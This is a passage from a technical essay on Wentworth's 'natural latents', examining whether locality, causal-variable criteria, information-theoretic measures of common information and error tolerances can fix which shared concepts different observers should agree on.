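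This can work very well when many features track the same division. Suppose half the animals are dogs and half are cats, and each of many yes-or-no features indicates the right kind 90% of the time, independently of the other features given the kind. One feature leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the kind, so the kind is not strongly redundant over single features. Fifteen features together leave less than 0.0002 bits. If two people classify animals by the majority of separate sets of 15 features, they disagree about roughly one animal in 15,000.

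But the agreement depends on the pool of features people choose from. Suppose another group of features, such as a collar, a smell of shampoo and a lack of fleas, tracks in the same way whether an animal is a pet or a stray. People who choose from this group will agree just as closely, but about a different division. Someone who draws evenly from both groups can find both divisions. If the pool contains 1,000 features that track whether the animal is a pet and only 15 that track its species, a random choice of 15 will usually include none that track species. Calling a set of axes "typical" therefore assumes something about how common different kinds of features are.

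We could avoid that assumption by counting every possible feature equally, but then, by Watanabe's theorem, there would be no clusters. So robustness can support a category only when something other than robustness limits the pool of features.

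## Can locality in space and time settle which variables to use?

Wentworth's main reply to the problem of mixed variables is that physics limits which mixtures anyone has reason to consider. Things directly affect only what is near them, so there is a preferred way to divide the world into small regions of space and time, or patches. In his view, it makes no sense to rotate together the states of five patches that are far apart, and an agent's senses would not normally deliver such combinations. People can still describe the inside of each patch as they like. This is harmless if each patch is one observable, because each observable is then redescribed separately.

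Appealing to locality would pass the partition test, since it gives a reason in the world to prefer one division. It works only if locality singles out a division and reasonable descriptions are consistent with it.

### Reasonable descriptions that are not local

Erik Jenner, one of the critics who had raised the problem in 2023, doubted that reasonable descriptions are always local. Physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's position relative to it. The centre of mass depends on every particle, however far apart they are. Jenner concluded that Wentworth must mean something narrower than the descriptions physicists might want to use.

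The forces between objects do not always give a reason to prefer the local description either. Suppose two equal weights slide along a line between two walls. A spring joins each weight to its nearest wall, and a third spring, nine times as stiff, joins the weights to each other. If the surrounding air jostles them at a steady temperature, their displacements are normal variables with a correlation of 0.9. As in the rotation example, their sum and difference are independent, and each also oscillates without affecting the other. Someone who wanted the variables that interact least would choose the sum and difference, and would find no dependence for a latent to explain. Locality gives a reason to prefer the displacements only if it means nearness in space and not just a lack of interaction.

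Jenner's other concern was that many local changes to overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to a global change. For example, in a row of 100 cells that each hold a bit, we can replace the second bit with its exclusive-or with the first, then the third with its exclusive-or with the new second, and so on along the row. Each step is reversible and involves only two neighbouring cells, but the last cell ends up recording whether the row originally held an odd number of 1s.

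Working from the far end of the row avoids this. Each new bit then records only whether a cell differs from its left-hand neighbour, and the first cell stays as it was. Even this change, which never combines distant cells, can destroy a natural latent. If all 100 cells always hold the same fair bit, that bit is a strong natural latent over the cells. After the change, the first cell holds the bit and the other 99 hold 0, so the natural latent is a constant.

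If we group the cells into ten patches of ten and compare neighbours only within a patch, the first cell of each patch keeps its bit and the latent survives. The nine comparisons across the borders between patches would destroy it. Wentworth is therefore right that the choice of variables within a patch is harmless. But his argument needs borders that no description crosses, and nearness alone does not determine where to draw them.

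Wentworth had a partial answer for one of his earlier definitions, which counted information as redundant if it survived a process that repeatedly redraws variables at random, given the values of the others. He suggested redrawing small groups of variables together, so that mixing a few variables would make no difference. Jenner thought it sometimes would, and a small example confirms this. Suppose four variables hold the same bit and the process redraws three at a time, so the remaining one always preserves the bit. Replacing the fourth variable with its exclusive-or with the third makes it 0 whatever the bit is. When the process then redraws the first three together, the bit is lost. This change mixes only two variables, fewer than the process redraws at once. Wentworth had applied the idea to systems with infinitely many variables, but Jenner wanted a theory that also handles finite ones.

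### What the lightcone theorem assumes

Wentworth's lightcone theorem applies to a network of variables that have already been chosen, where each depends directly only on its neighbours. A sampling process starts with a state X⁰ drawn from their joint distribution. Each step redraws some of the variables, no two of them neighbours, from their distribution given the variables next to them. After T steps, this gives a new state, Xᵀ, with the same distribution as X⁰. According to the theorem, any variables in Xᵀ that are at least 2T links apart are independent given X⁰.

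The proof depends on influence crossing at most one link per step. Suppose the variables form a row and T is 10. The final value at position 0 can depend only on the starting values and random draws between positions −10 and 10. The final value at position 25 can depend only on those between 15 and 35. These ranges don't overlap, so once X⁰ is known, the two values share no source of randomness.

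X⁰ is therefore a mediator between distant parts of the network. But it has as many variables as the state it explains, and the theorem does not require any part of the network to reveal it. Wentworth hoped that a much smaller summary of X⁰ would be enough. The shared bit is enough in the row of identical bits, because redrawing a cell given its neighbours always returns the same bit. The shared bit therefore stays the same through any number of steps and explains all the dependence.

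However, the theorem takes the network as given, and the network depends on how the system is described. If we describe the same row by the differences between neighbours, the variables are independent and the network has no links. The theorem still holds, but there is no dependence between the variables for it to explain.

### Sensors in small regions

A commenter on natural latents gave another reason to expect agreement. An agent is part of the world, and its sensors and actuators each occupy a small region, so it has to divide spacetime into small blocks, or "voxels", in some way. The commenter granted that the blocks could be coarser or finer, even varying by place or by direction in spacetime, but expected locality to settle most of what agents need as a starting point.

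This helps explain the choice of variables for an animal with eyes and skin. But a sensor in one place can record a mixture of signals from many places. Each microphone in the earlier example occupies a few cubic centimetres but picks up every voice in the room. Each number in an MRI scanner's raw data combines signals from a whole slice of the body, and a computer has to separate them to produce a picture. An agent that received only the raw numbers would have to work out the spatial layout for itself.

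The freedom the commenter conceded also matters because the size of the chunks can determine whether a latent meets the strong redundancy condition.

### Whether the dynamics determine the parts

Physicists have studied a version of this problem in quantum mechanics. A quantum system has a space of possible states and a Hamiltonian, an operator that determines the system's energies and how it changes over time. Neither comes with a division into parts. *Quantum Mereology* (Carroll and Singh, 2020) points out that even a system of just two qubits, the simplest quantum objects, can be split into two qubits in infinitely many ways.

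*Locality from the Spectrum* (Cotler, Penington and Ranard, 2017) asks whether a system's energies are enough to find a division in which only small groups of parts interact directly. For most Hamiltonians, no exact division of this kind exists. If ten qubits interact at most two at a time, their Hamiltonian has 436 adjustable numbers. But ten qubits have 1,024 energies, so almost all lists of energies fit no such Hamiltonian.

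Interactions in the world around us seem to be local, at least approximately. Cotler and colleagues argue that when an exact local division exists, it is nearly always unique. They count divisions as the same if they differ only by changes within each part or in the order of the parts, and the conditions for natural latents don't depend on these differences either. This result is close to what Wentworth needs, because locality then determines the parts without anyone specifying them beforehand.

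The evidence is incomplete. They proved that if a single Hamiltonian in a given class has a unique local division, then almost all Hamiltonians in the class do. To look for such examples, they took 1,000 random Hamiltonians of a seven-qubit chain, with the same interaction between every pair of neighbours, and searched by computer for a second local division. They never found one. They expect the result to extend to larger systems, but their theorems cover only systems with finitely many parts, each with finitely many dimensions. The theorems do not directly cover electrons or the fields of particle physics, which need a more general definition of a part.

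Locality can also fail to single out one description, even when it holds exactly. The one-dimensional Ising model describes a row of quantum magnets, each interacting with its neighbours. Physicists can rewrite it with new variables, some of which record whether adjacent magnets agree, and the interactions are local in both versions. This closely resembles describing the row of cells by differences between neighbours. The two descriptions may have different natural latents.

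Approximate locality may be much less selective. *Wave packets from the spectrum* (2026) describes a later finding that typical random Hamiltonians are very close to ones whose parts interact at most two at a time, if one chooses the right division. The error in the energies shrinks exponentially as the system grows. Cotler and colleagues had thought their negative result might extend to approximate locality. If almost any dynamics look nearly local under some division, finding such a division is weak evidence that its parts are real. However, the finding allows any two parts to interact, and a layout in space also requires each part to interact with only a few others.

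Carroll and Singh instead look for a division into a system and its environment in which the system behaves almost classically. For each candidate division, they start with the system in a well-defined position and not entangled with the environment (entanglement is a quantum form of dependence). They then calculate how quickly entanglement grows and how quickly the position becomes uncertain, express both as entropies, and choose the division that minimizes the larger of the two. Under a bad division, a cat would almost immediately become entangled with its surroundings in an astronomical number of ways.

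This comes closer to explaining why people divide the world into objects. But Carroll and Singh fix the sizes of the system and the environment beforehand, although they think the method could be extended to choose those sizes. They also chose classical behaviour as the criterion because it makes a division useful. Most Hamiltonians have no division that meets this criterion.

Both methods use the dynamics, which the conditions for natural latents ignore. Adding the dynamics would not in itself revive the metric objection, because how a system changes over time is a fact about the world. Cotler and colleagues also suggest why observers would favour a local division. In a randomly chosen division, an observer who started out in a few parts would quickly spread over all of them, so observers probably could not last there. This would explain why people, animals and machines all think in terms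 of places, but it would not settle how large a place they should treat as one observable.

### Woodward's criteria for causal variables

The philosopher James Woodward has proposed criteria for choosing variables without relying on space. In his theory, X is a cause of Y if an intervention that changes X and nothing else relevant would change Y. Good variables are ones that make such relationships clear.

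One criterion is that we should be able to set each variable to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. This excludes listing a parcel's length in both centimetres and inches, since nobody can change one without the other. It removes the duplicate that changed the clusters and made length a weak natural latent. It still allows two copies of a record, because someone could alter one without changing the other. But it also allows both of Spirtes's descriptions of two particles, because every pair of values for the mixed variables corresponds to some pair of positions.

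Even this criterion depends on what we treat as possible. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, gives the example of two railway tracks. If there can be only one train, both tracks can't be occupied at once, so "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" are not independent facts. They are independent if there could have been a second train.

Woodward also asks for stability and proportionality. Stability means that a causal relationship should persist when background conditions change, and proportionality means that changes in the cause should line up with changes in the effect. McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* discusses Stephen Yablo's example of proportionality, in which a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet chip. "Red or not red" is a better variable than a list of every shade, because many changes of shade don't affect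 whether the pigeon pecks.

Franklin-Hall (2016) objects in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* that Woodward's theory does not constrain variables enough to pick out the right level of detail. A variable with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan" matches the pecking just as well as "red or not red". McDonald replies that a variable must cover every relevant possibility, and a chip could also be beige. At a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, though, the two-colour variable would be acceptable. The reply works, but it makes the right variable depend on which possibilities count as relevant.

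Another of Woodward's criteria, that interventions on a variable should be well defined, counts against some mixtures. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, discusses total cholesterol, which combines a type that protects against heart disease with one that promotes it. Two diets could produce the same total but have opposite effects on the heart, so the total is a poor variable for studying heart disease. Dong adds that it might be a good one for other outcomes. Similarly, the centre of mass is the right variable for predicting the path of a thrown hammer, but it isn't enough to predict whether the handle will hit the wall.

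Woodward does not think this dependence on aims makes the choice of variables subjective, because once the aim is to explain causes, facts about the system determine which variables serve it. This is a fair defence of his criteria as a guide for scientists, but it is less useful for finding one set of variables for all minds, since two minds may want to explain different effects.

### Scale and instruments

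A broader objection is that every description of the physical world depends on a scale and on the instruments used to observe it. The gas example seems to avoid this objection. Wentworth argues that a gas's energy, volume and number of particles summarise everything that helps predict its motion after a short time, whether the predictor is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

Critics answer that physicists must decide which arrangements of molecules to treat as the same before they can define a gas's entropy, and that other observers could decide differently. They also argue that different physical theories work at different scales and do not merge smoothly into one description. On this view, AI systems trained on photographs and text may form similar concepts because they share data that people collected with human instruments at a human scale.

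A mug of coffee shows what is right about this. Suppose the two observables are the coffee's states at two different times. If the times are a second apart, the latent has to include the temperatures of different parts of the coffee, because hot and cool regions last that long. If they are ten minutes apart, the average temperature may be nearly enough. After a day the coffee is at room temperature, and you can infer almost nothing from its state about how hot it was at the start. An observer who lives for a second would therefore have reason to use different latents from one who lives for a century.

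But these latents do not contradict one another. Each is the answer to a question about a particular interval, and either observer could check the other's answer. With clustering, two people could ask the same question about the same four parcels and still disagree about how to group them. Dependence on scale does make it less likely that all minds will share concepts, because minds that work at different scales may rarely ask the same questions.

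### Whether distance in space is another metric

Natural latents were supposed to avoid relying on a metric. Locality does rely on one, distance in space, but it measures where things are rather than how alike they are. A robin is closer to the worm in its beak than to any robin in the next county, so a rule that divides the world by place does not decide in advance that robins belong together. Whether distant robins share a latent has to be discovered.

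Physics also constrains this metric, whereas nothing constrained the choice between weight and length for the parcels. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so two events 3 metres and one nanosecond apart cannot affect each other, whatever units we use. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances and times, but they agree about which events could influence which. Much of the argument from locality depends only on this agreement.

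We may even be able to derive distances from dependence. Cotler and colleagues describe proposals that treat two parts of a quantum system as close if they have a lot of mutual information. When the dynamics are known, they think the speed at which influence spreads may be a more natural measure. Both approaches require finding the parts first.

Drawing the patches brings the metric back in a smaller role. Dividing a room into equal cubes requires choosing their size, and the speed of light gives no reason to prefer cubes to slabs. If a latent stays almost the same across many sizes and shapes, the choice of patches matters little. Otherwise, locality doesn't determine which version of the latent is the real one.

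### Data with no spatial layout

Locality gives much less guidance about data such as survey answers. Suppose a survey asks whether the government should raise taxes and whether it should raise spending. 45% of respondents say yes to both, 45% say no to both, and 5% give each of the two mixed answers. The two answers share about 0.53 bits of information, which a latent such as a person's general view of government might explain.

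An analyst could instead record the answer about taxes and whether the two answers match. The second variable has an ordinary meaning, since someone who gives matching answers roughly favours leaving the budget deficit alone. Together, the two variables contain the same information as the original answers. But 90% of people give matching answers whatever they think about taxes, so the variables are independent and there is no correlation for a latent to explain.

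Location in space can't settle which of these descriptions to use. Both answers come from the same brain, and the boxes on the form are separate only because the survey's designer wrote separate questions. Woodward's criteria don't clearly settle it either, because it is hard to say what it would mean to change someone's opinion about taxes without changing anything else they think. Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, argues that these criteria are difficult to apply in the social sciences in general, and proposes a complementary way to assess variables.

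Locality does support a division by person, since respondents occupy different places. If each observable is a large group of respondents, the natural latent is roughly how opinion divides in the population. This latent is the same under both ways of recording the answers, because neither mixes one person's answers with another's. So locality can help justify a concept such as "a divided electorate", but not "left-wing" or "extraverted", which are supposed to explain how one person's answers fit together.

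## How small can the errors be, and when do the conditions count as met?

Observers who agree on the variables and the chunks will still rarely find an exact natural latent. In the survey, 90% of respondents gave matching answers about taxes and spending, but all four combinations of answers occurred, so only a constant is exactly redundant. Whether an approximate natural latent exists depends on how much error someone allows. Research on what two variables have in common, some of it fifty years old, shows how small the errors can be.

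### Two measures of common information

Mutual information is the number of bits that X1 and X2 share, but there may be no variable that contains exactly those bits. In the 1970s, information theorists introduced two other measures of what variables share, and each corresponds to one of the conditions for a natural latent.

Gács–Körner common information corresponds to redundancy. It is the entropy of the largest variable that someone could work out with certainty from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. For the two-bit strings with a shared first bit, it is 1 bit. If Q is any variable of this kind, adding it to X1 provides nothing new, so

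I(X1;X2) = I(X1,Q;X2) = I(Q;X2) + I(X1;X2|Q) = H(Q) + I(X1;X2|Q).

The last step holds because X2 determines Q. An exactly redundant variable therefore accounts for as many bits of the mutual information as it contains, and its mediation error is the remainder. Gács–Körner common information can't exceed the mutual information, and the two are equal only if the largest redundant variable is also a mediator.

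Wyner common information corresponds to mediation. It is the smallest value of I(Λ;X1,X2) among latents that mediate exactly, so it measures how much information a latent needs to explain all of the dependence between X1 and X2. *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation* (Tan, 2021) describes it in terms of a simulation. Two machines that cannot communicate have to produce X1 and X2 with nearly the right joint probabilities, using their own sources of randomness and a shared string of random bits. Wyner common information is the number of shared bits they need per round, over many rounds. It is never less than the mutual information, because an exact mediator has to account for everything X1 and X2 share.

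For the survey answers, the Gács–Körner value is 0, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the Wyner value is 0.87 bits. The simplest complete explanation is a hidden yes-or-no leaning that each answer matches about 95% of the time, independently of the other answer. This explanation contains more information than the two answers share.

An exact natural latent makes the Gács–Körner value, the mutual information and the Wyner value equal. Because the latent is redundant and explains all the dependence between the variables, its entropy equals the mutual information. The Gács–Körner value is therefore at least the mutual information and the Wyner value is at most the mutual information. Equality follows because the reverse inequalities always hold.

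For variables with finitely many values, either equality is also enough for an exact natural latent to exist. If the Gács–Körner value equals the mutual information, the largest redundant variable has no mediation error. If the Wyner value equals the mutual information, some mediator exactly satisfies the weaker, stochastic form of redundancy, and removing its noise gives a deterministic natural latent.

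Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, studied these measures for use in cryptography. They called a pair of variables "perfectly resolvable" if it has what is now called an exact natural latent. They defined a pair's "region of tension" as the set of combinations of mediation error and the two conditional redundancy errors that latents can achieve. The region contains the origin, where all three errors are zero, only if the pair is perfectly resolvable.

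Any two of the errors can be zero at once. For example, if the latent is X1, the only error is the uncertainty about X1 that remains once X2 is known.

More data of the same kind does not close the gap. Suppose Alice sees a million respondents' answers about taxes, Bob sees the same people's answers about spending, and both know the probabilities. They want to write down the same string of random bits without communicating, and they will accept a small chance of a mismatch. Gács and Körner proved that as the number of respondents grows and the chance of a mismatch shrinks to zero, the bits per respondent also shrink to zero. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) rederives their condition for extracting all the mutual information by showing that when that condition fails, the region of tension stays away from the point of zero error. Repeated observations help only when they share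 an unknown cause, as several readings of one temperature do.

### What a little noise changes

Suppose X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy of it, except that a fresh coin toss sometimes replaces the copy.

| Chance of replacement | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0 bits | 0.955 bits | 0.995 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits | 0.714 bits | 0.942 bits |

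Noise of 1% reduces the extractable information from 1 bit to zero, although the variables still share 0.955 bits. The Gács–Körner value depends only on which combinations of values are possible, not on how likely they are, and any noise makes every combination possible. An observer who rules out noise therefore has an exact natural latent, while one who allows for even a one-in-a-million chance of noise has none, because only a constant is then exactly redundant and it leaves all the shared information unexplained.

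The approximate conditions are much less sensitive to noise than the exact ones. With 1% noise, we can take X1 as the latent. It satisfies the mediation condition exactly, and X1 determines it, while X2 leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. A guess at the latent from X2 is wrong once in 200 tries. A tolerance of 0.05 bits is therefore enough for X1 to count as a natural latent, even though the noise rules out an exact one.

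### A sum rule for the errors

The 2026 post that reported half a bit for the die also derived an identity connecting the three errors. It holds for any latent and any distribution if the quantities are finite. The derivation uses the chain rule, which splits the information several variables provide into what one provides and what the others add.

1. Split the information that both observables provide about Λ, starting with X2. This gives I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X2).
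2. Split the information that Λ and X1 together provide about X2 in both possible orders. This gives I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).
3. Solve the second equation for I(Λ;X2|X1) and add the first. The term I(Λ;X2) cancels, which leaves

I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1,X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ) − I(X1;X2).

The left side is the total redundancy error. The right side is the information in the latent, plus the dependence it leaves unexplained, minus the information the observables share. For the normal latent behind two variables with a correlation of 0.9, the right side is 2.12 + 0 − 1.20, or about 0.93 bits, which matches the sum of the two redundancy errors found earlier, 0.46 bits each.

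*Assisted Common Information* (2011) already covered the case with no mediation error. In that case, the smallest possible total redundancy error is the Wyner common information minus the mutual information. For the survey answers, this difference is 0.34 bits, or 0.17 bits for each answer if the errors are equal.

The identity also shows that the conditions conflict when the size of the latent changes. A larger latent can explain more of the dependence, but more of its content may be impossible to infer from one observable. If two latents carry the same amount of information about the observables, the one with less mediation error has less redundancy error by the same number of bits. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* similarly concludes that, for the entropy form of redundancy, the errors don't trade off among latents with the same entropy.

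### The smallest errors for normal variables

To find the smallest redundancy error for a given mediation error, we therefore need the smallest latent that leaves at most that much dependence unexplained. Sula and Gastpar (2019) solved this problem for normal variables in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*.

Let ρ be the correlation between X1 and X2, taken as positive, and let α be the correlation that remains between them once someone knows Λ. The mediation error is then −½ log₂(1 − α²). Sula and Gastpar proved that no latent with this mediation error, normal or otherwise, carries less information about the observables than

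½ log₂ [(1 + ρ)(1 − α) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + α))].

Putting this into the sum rule cancels most of the factors and leaves a total redundancy error of log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + α)]. The larger of the two redundancy errors must be at least half of this:

½ log₂ [(1 + ρ)/(1 + α)].

A symmetric normal latent reaches this limit for both observables at once. The table shows the trade-off for a correlation of 0.9, where the observables share 1.20 bits.

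| Mediation error | Smallest redundancy error for each observable |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 0.05 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 0.10 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 0.18 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 0.50 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1.20 bits | 0 bits |

The first small allowance lowers the redundancy error the most. Leaving 0.05 bits unexplained, about 4% of the information the observables share, reduces the error by more than a third. At the other end of the table, the latent is a constant and explains none of that information.

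With exact mediation, α is zero and the redundancy error is ½ log₂(1 + ρ). For weakly correlated variables, this error is larger than the information they share. At a correlation of 0.5, the redundancy error is 0.29 bits for each observable, but the observables share only 0.21 bits.

If we want the largest of the three errors to be as small as possible, the mediation and redundancy errors should be equal. Setting the two formulas equal gives α = ρ/(1 + ρ), so the smallest possible value of the largest error is

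−½ log₂ [1 − (ρ/(1 + ρ))²].

This is about 0.18 bits at a correlation of 0.9, and it approaches 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1. The entropy form of redundancy cannot give a smaller error, because H(Λ|X1) is never less than I(Λ;X2|X1).

The latent that achieves this balance has the same correlation with each observable as the observables have with each other. If X1 and X2 are readings from two thermometers, a reading from a third thermometer of the same quality is such a latent. Any two of the three readings are related in the same way, so all three errors are equal. The temperature itself explains the dependence perfectly, but its redundancy errors are 0.46 bits, so by this standard the noisy third reading is a better natural latent than the temperature.

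### The jump at perfect correlation

As the correlation approaches 1, the redundancy error at exact mediation rises towards half a bit. If the correlation is exactly 1, the observables are identical, so either one can serve as the latent and every error is zero. At that point the smallest balanced error also drops from 0.21 bits to zero.

The half-bit error also occurs with variables that aren't normal, as in the die example with a single unknown chance and in Carol's coin. Two batches of 1,000 flips together carry about 4.88 bits of information about the coin's bias, and the batches share about 3.88 bits. Because the bias mediates exactly, its two redundancy errors add up to 4.88 − 3.88 = 1 bit, or half a bit each.

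The 2026 post concludes that a fully shared concept is hardest to achieve when observers agree almost perfectly. This is true when measured in bits, but it gives a misleading impression of what the observers fail to share. As thermometers become more accurate, the missing half bit concerns a finer difference in temperature and becomes smaller relative to what the thermometers share.

The jump depends on the variables having infinitely many possible values. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran proved that for variables with a fixed, finite number of values, a small change in the probabilities changes the achievable errors only slightly. For the bit with 1% noise, their bound guarantees that some latent has every error below 0.1 bits. But the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of values, so it gives no guarantee for real numbers recorded to unlimited precision. Coarse displays avoid the jump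 in practice. The thermometers that showed only 1-kelvin bins, for example, discarded the digits on which they were likely to disagree.

### An absolute limit or a relative one

The threshold test is whether some principle determines how much error to tolerate. Discussions of natural latents mostly don't specify this tolerance. When Wentworth and Lorell use large random sets of dogs as observables, they note that the conditions hold only approximately and that the useful properties still hold under approximation, but they set no limit on the error.

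If every error must be at most 0.1 bits, no latent for two normal variables qualifies when their correlation is above about 0.56, unless it is exactly 1. At weaker correlations some latent qualifies, and below about 0.36 even a constant does, because the variables share less than 0.1 bits of information. An absolute limit can therefore reject every latent for two variables that almost coincide, even though it accepts an uninformative one for two that are nearly unrelated. With a limit of 0.21 bits, every pair of normal variables has a latent that qualifies.

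We could instead limit the errors to 10% of the information the observables share. At a correlation of 0.9, the smallest balanced error is 15% of the shared information, so no latent passes. At 0.99 it is 7%, so one does. The correlation must be at least about 0.97 for a latent to pass. With a 20% limit, it would have to be at least about 0.83.

The two kinds of limit can also conflict over chunk size. In the earlier example, the measurements have a standard normal latent and independent noise with standard deviation 0.5. Only each chunk's average matters, and for two chunks of equal size, the correlation between their averages rises with the number of measurements in each.

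| Measurements in each chunk | Correlation of averages | Shared information | Smallest balanced error | Error as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 bits | 0.159 bits | 22% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.38 bits | 0.189 bits | 14% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.84 bits | 0.198 bits | 11% |
| 12 | 0.98 | 2.31 bits | 0.203 bits | 9% |

With a limit of 0.2 bits, a natural latent exists for chunks of one, three or six measurements, but not for chunks of twelve. With a limit of 10%, it exists only for chunks of twelve. Every row uses measurements from the same source, so whether a natural latent exists depends on both the chunk size and the kind of limit.

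A relative limit seems more sensible here, because more evidence makes a latent easier to accept. It also works better for concepts with many features. If two observables have ten unrelated features, each with a correlation of 0.9, they share about 12 bits and the smallest balanced error is about 1.8 bits. Under an absolute limit of 1 bit, a latent for all ten features would fail, but a latent for each feature separately would pass. The relative error is 15% in both cases.

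Under a relative limit, a latent can omit small facts when the observables share a lot of other information. Suppose two photographs of a room share 1,000 bits about the wallpaper and 1 bit about whether there is a cat. A latent that records only the wallpaper leaves about 0.1% of the shared information unexplained. It passes a relative limit of 10% but fails an absolute limit of 0.1 bits because it omits the cat.

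### How the tolerance changes a concept

The tolerance can determine what a latent contains as well as whether it qualifies. Sula and Gastpar extended their result to observables with several normally distributed features. Within each observable, one can choose axes so that each feature is related to only one feature of the other observable. The smallest latent for a given mediation error then reduces every correlation above a certain value to that value and ignores any feature whose correlation is already below it.

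For example, suppose two cameras record three unrelated features of an object, with correlations between the cameras of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4. The cameras share about 2.54 bits. As the allowed mediation error rises, the latent with the least total redundancy error loses whole features one at a time. It tracks all three features at 0.2 bits, the two strongest at 0.5 bits, and only the strongest at 1.7 bits.

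One way to choose the tolerance is to start from what the latent is for. Suppose Alice wants to infer her latent from Bob's with at most a 1% chance of a wrong guess. It is enough to keep her uncertainty below 0.02 bits, which the translation bound guarantees if each of its three errors is below about 0.007 bits. This gives the tolerance a clear meaning, but someone whose purpose allows more mistakes would choose a larger one. It is also very strict, because for normal variables no latent keeps all three errors that small unless the correlation is below about 0.11 or exactly 1.

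### A number instead of a metric

Choosing a tolerance still leaves much less freedom than choosing a metric. The errors are in bits, and by the invariance proof, redescribing each observable separately doesn't change them. *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) lists the same property for the size of the smallest latent at each mediation error. So the whole trade-off stays the same, including the smallest balanced error.

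The trade-off exists for other distributions too, but is usually hard to calculate. In 2020 no formula was known for most distributions, and even for the noisy bit researchers had only a bound and a conjecture. An observer may therefore be unable to tell whether a better latent exists, but that is because the calculation is hard, not because the observer has a free choice.

For given observables, every latent that passes at a tolerance of 0.1 bits also passes at 0.2 bits, so loosening the tolerance can only add latents to the list. By contrast, changing the units for the parcels replaced one grouping with another that contradicted it.

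The one exception is that the best latent can depend on how we choose to combine the three errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the balanced latent has three errors of about 0.085 bits, while a constant has a mediation error of 0.21 bits and no redundancy error. The balanced latent therefore has the smaller maximum error, but the constant has the smaller total, at about 0.21 bits compared with 0.25. No latent has a lower total than a constant at any correlation up to 0.5.

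The total is never less than the largest error and never more than three times it, so switching between these two rules matters no more than changing the tolerance by a factor of three. A change of units has no such limit, because it can multiply one feature's contribution to a distance by any amount.

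## Do observers who almost agree find the same latent?

With a tolerance for error, the guarantee covers latents that only nearly satisfy the conditions, but it still assumes that both observers assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. Real observers have seen different data, so at best their probabilities are close. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample to the claim that close distributions have close natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove.

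### The million-bit channel

A channel takes a random million-bit string, X1, and outputs another million-bit string, X2. It either copies its input or outputs random noise unrelated to it. If it copies, X2 equals X1 and the string itself is an exact natural latent. If it outputs noise, the strings share nothing and the natural latent is a constant. Alice is almost sure that the output is noise and gives copying a probability of 2^−50, about one in 10^15. Bob is almost sure that the channel copies and gives noise that same probability.

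The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. If the strings differ, Alice's probability for that pair is about 2^50 times Bob's, and if they match, Bob's is about 2^50 times hers.

Alice can use a constant as her latent. It has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the information she expects the strings to share. She sees a 2^−50 chance that they share a million bits, so the error is about 9 × 10^−10 bits. Bob can use X1 as his latent. It mediates perfectly, and its only error comes from the 2^−50 chance that X2 reveals nothing about it, so its error is also about 9 × 10^−10 bits. Both latents would pass any reasonable tolerance, even though Bob's contains a million bits more than Alice's.

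The theorem that two natural latents determine each other does not apply, because it requires all the errors to be computed under the same distribution. Under Bob's probabilities, Alice's constant has a mediation error of nearly a million bits.

Longer strings make the mismatch worse. If Alice and Bob each give the other's hypothesis a probability of 2^−100 and the strings have 2^50 bits, the divergence rises only to 100 bits and the errors fall to about 10^−15 bits, but the latents differ by about 10^15 bits. So no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

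*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) compares this problem to the noisy copy of a bit, where 1% noise reduced the extractable information to zero. In both cases, a possibility that someone thinks is unlikely has a large effect. Allowing small errors solved the problem for the noisy bit, but it doesn't help here because the errors are already tiny.

### A distance between distributions

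Fifty bits is a large disagreement, since the two observers' probabilities differ by a factor of 10^15. It may sound small next to the two million bits in the strings because KL divergence takes the logarithm of that factor.

By other measures, Alice and Bob are about as far apart as two observers can be. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two observers assign to any one event, so it runs from 0 to 1. Alice assigns a probability of almost 0 to the strings matching and Bob assigns almost 1, so their distance is almost 1. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much a single outcome reveals, on average, about which of two equally likely distributions produced it. Its maximum is 1 bit, and here it is less than 10^−13 bits below that.

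Wentworth and Lorell considered the explanation that a small KL divergence does not make two distributions close. But they were reluctant to give up KL divergence because it fits well with the rest of information theory and with thermodynamics, whose methods they hoped to use.

The metric objection therefore returns in a weaker form, about distance between probability distributions instead of between things. None of these three measures changes when someone redescribes the observables, even by mixing them. The choice of measure affects only which pairs of observers count as nearly agreeing, not which latents are natural for Alice or for Bob.

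The theorem would still fail under a different measure of how closely the observers agree, if we count the difference between latents in bits. Suppose Bob assigns copying a probability of 0.1%, while Alice stays at 2^−50. Their total variation distance is 0.001, their Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.0005 bits, and the KL divergence is below 0.04 bits in both directions. All three are small, and a constant is still a natural latent for Alice. But by Bob's probabilities the strings share about 1,000 bits on average, because he thinks there is a 0.1% chance that they share a million.

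Bob therefore needs a latent that explains those 1,000 bits. A "match record" works. It gives the string if X1 and X2 match and otherwise records only that they differ. Its errors add up to about 0.02 bits.

Alice would still be good at guessing Bob's latent. If she always guesses that the strings differ, she is right 99.9% of the time by Bob's probabilities. The two observers nearly agree if we count wrong guesses, but not if we count bits, because an average in bits gives a rare event more weight the more there is to learn from it.

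### Should their latents match?

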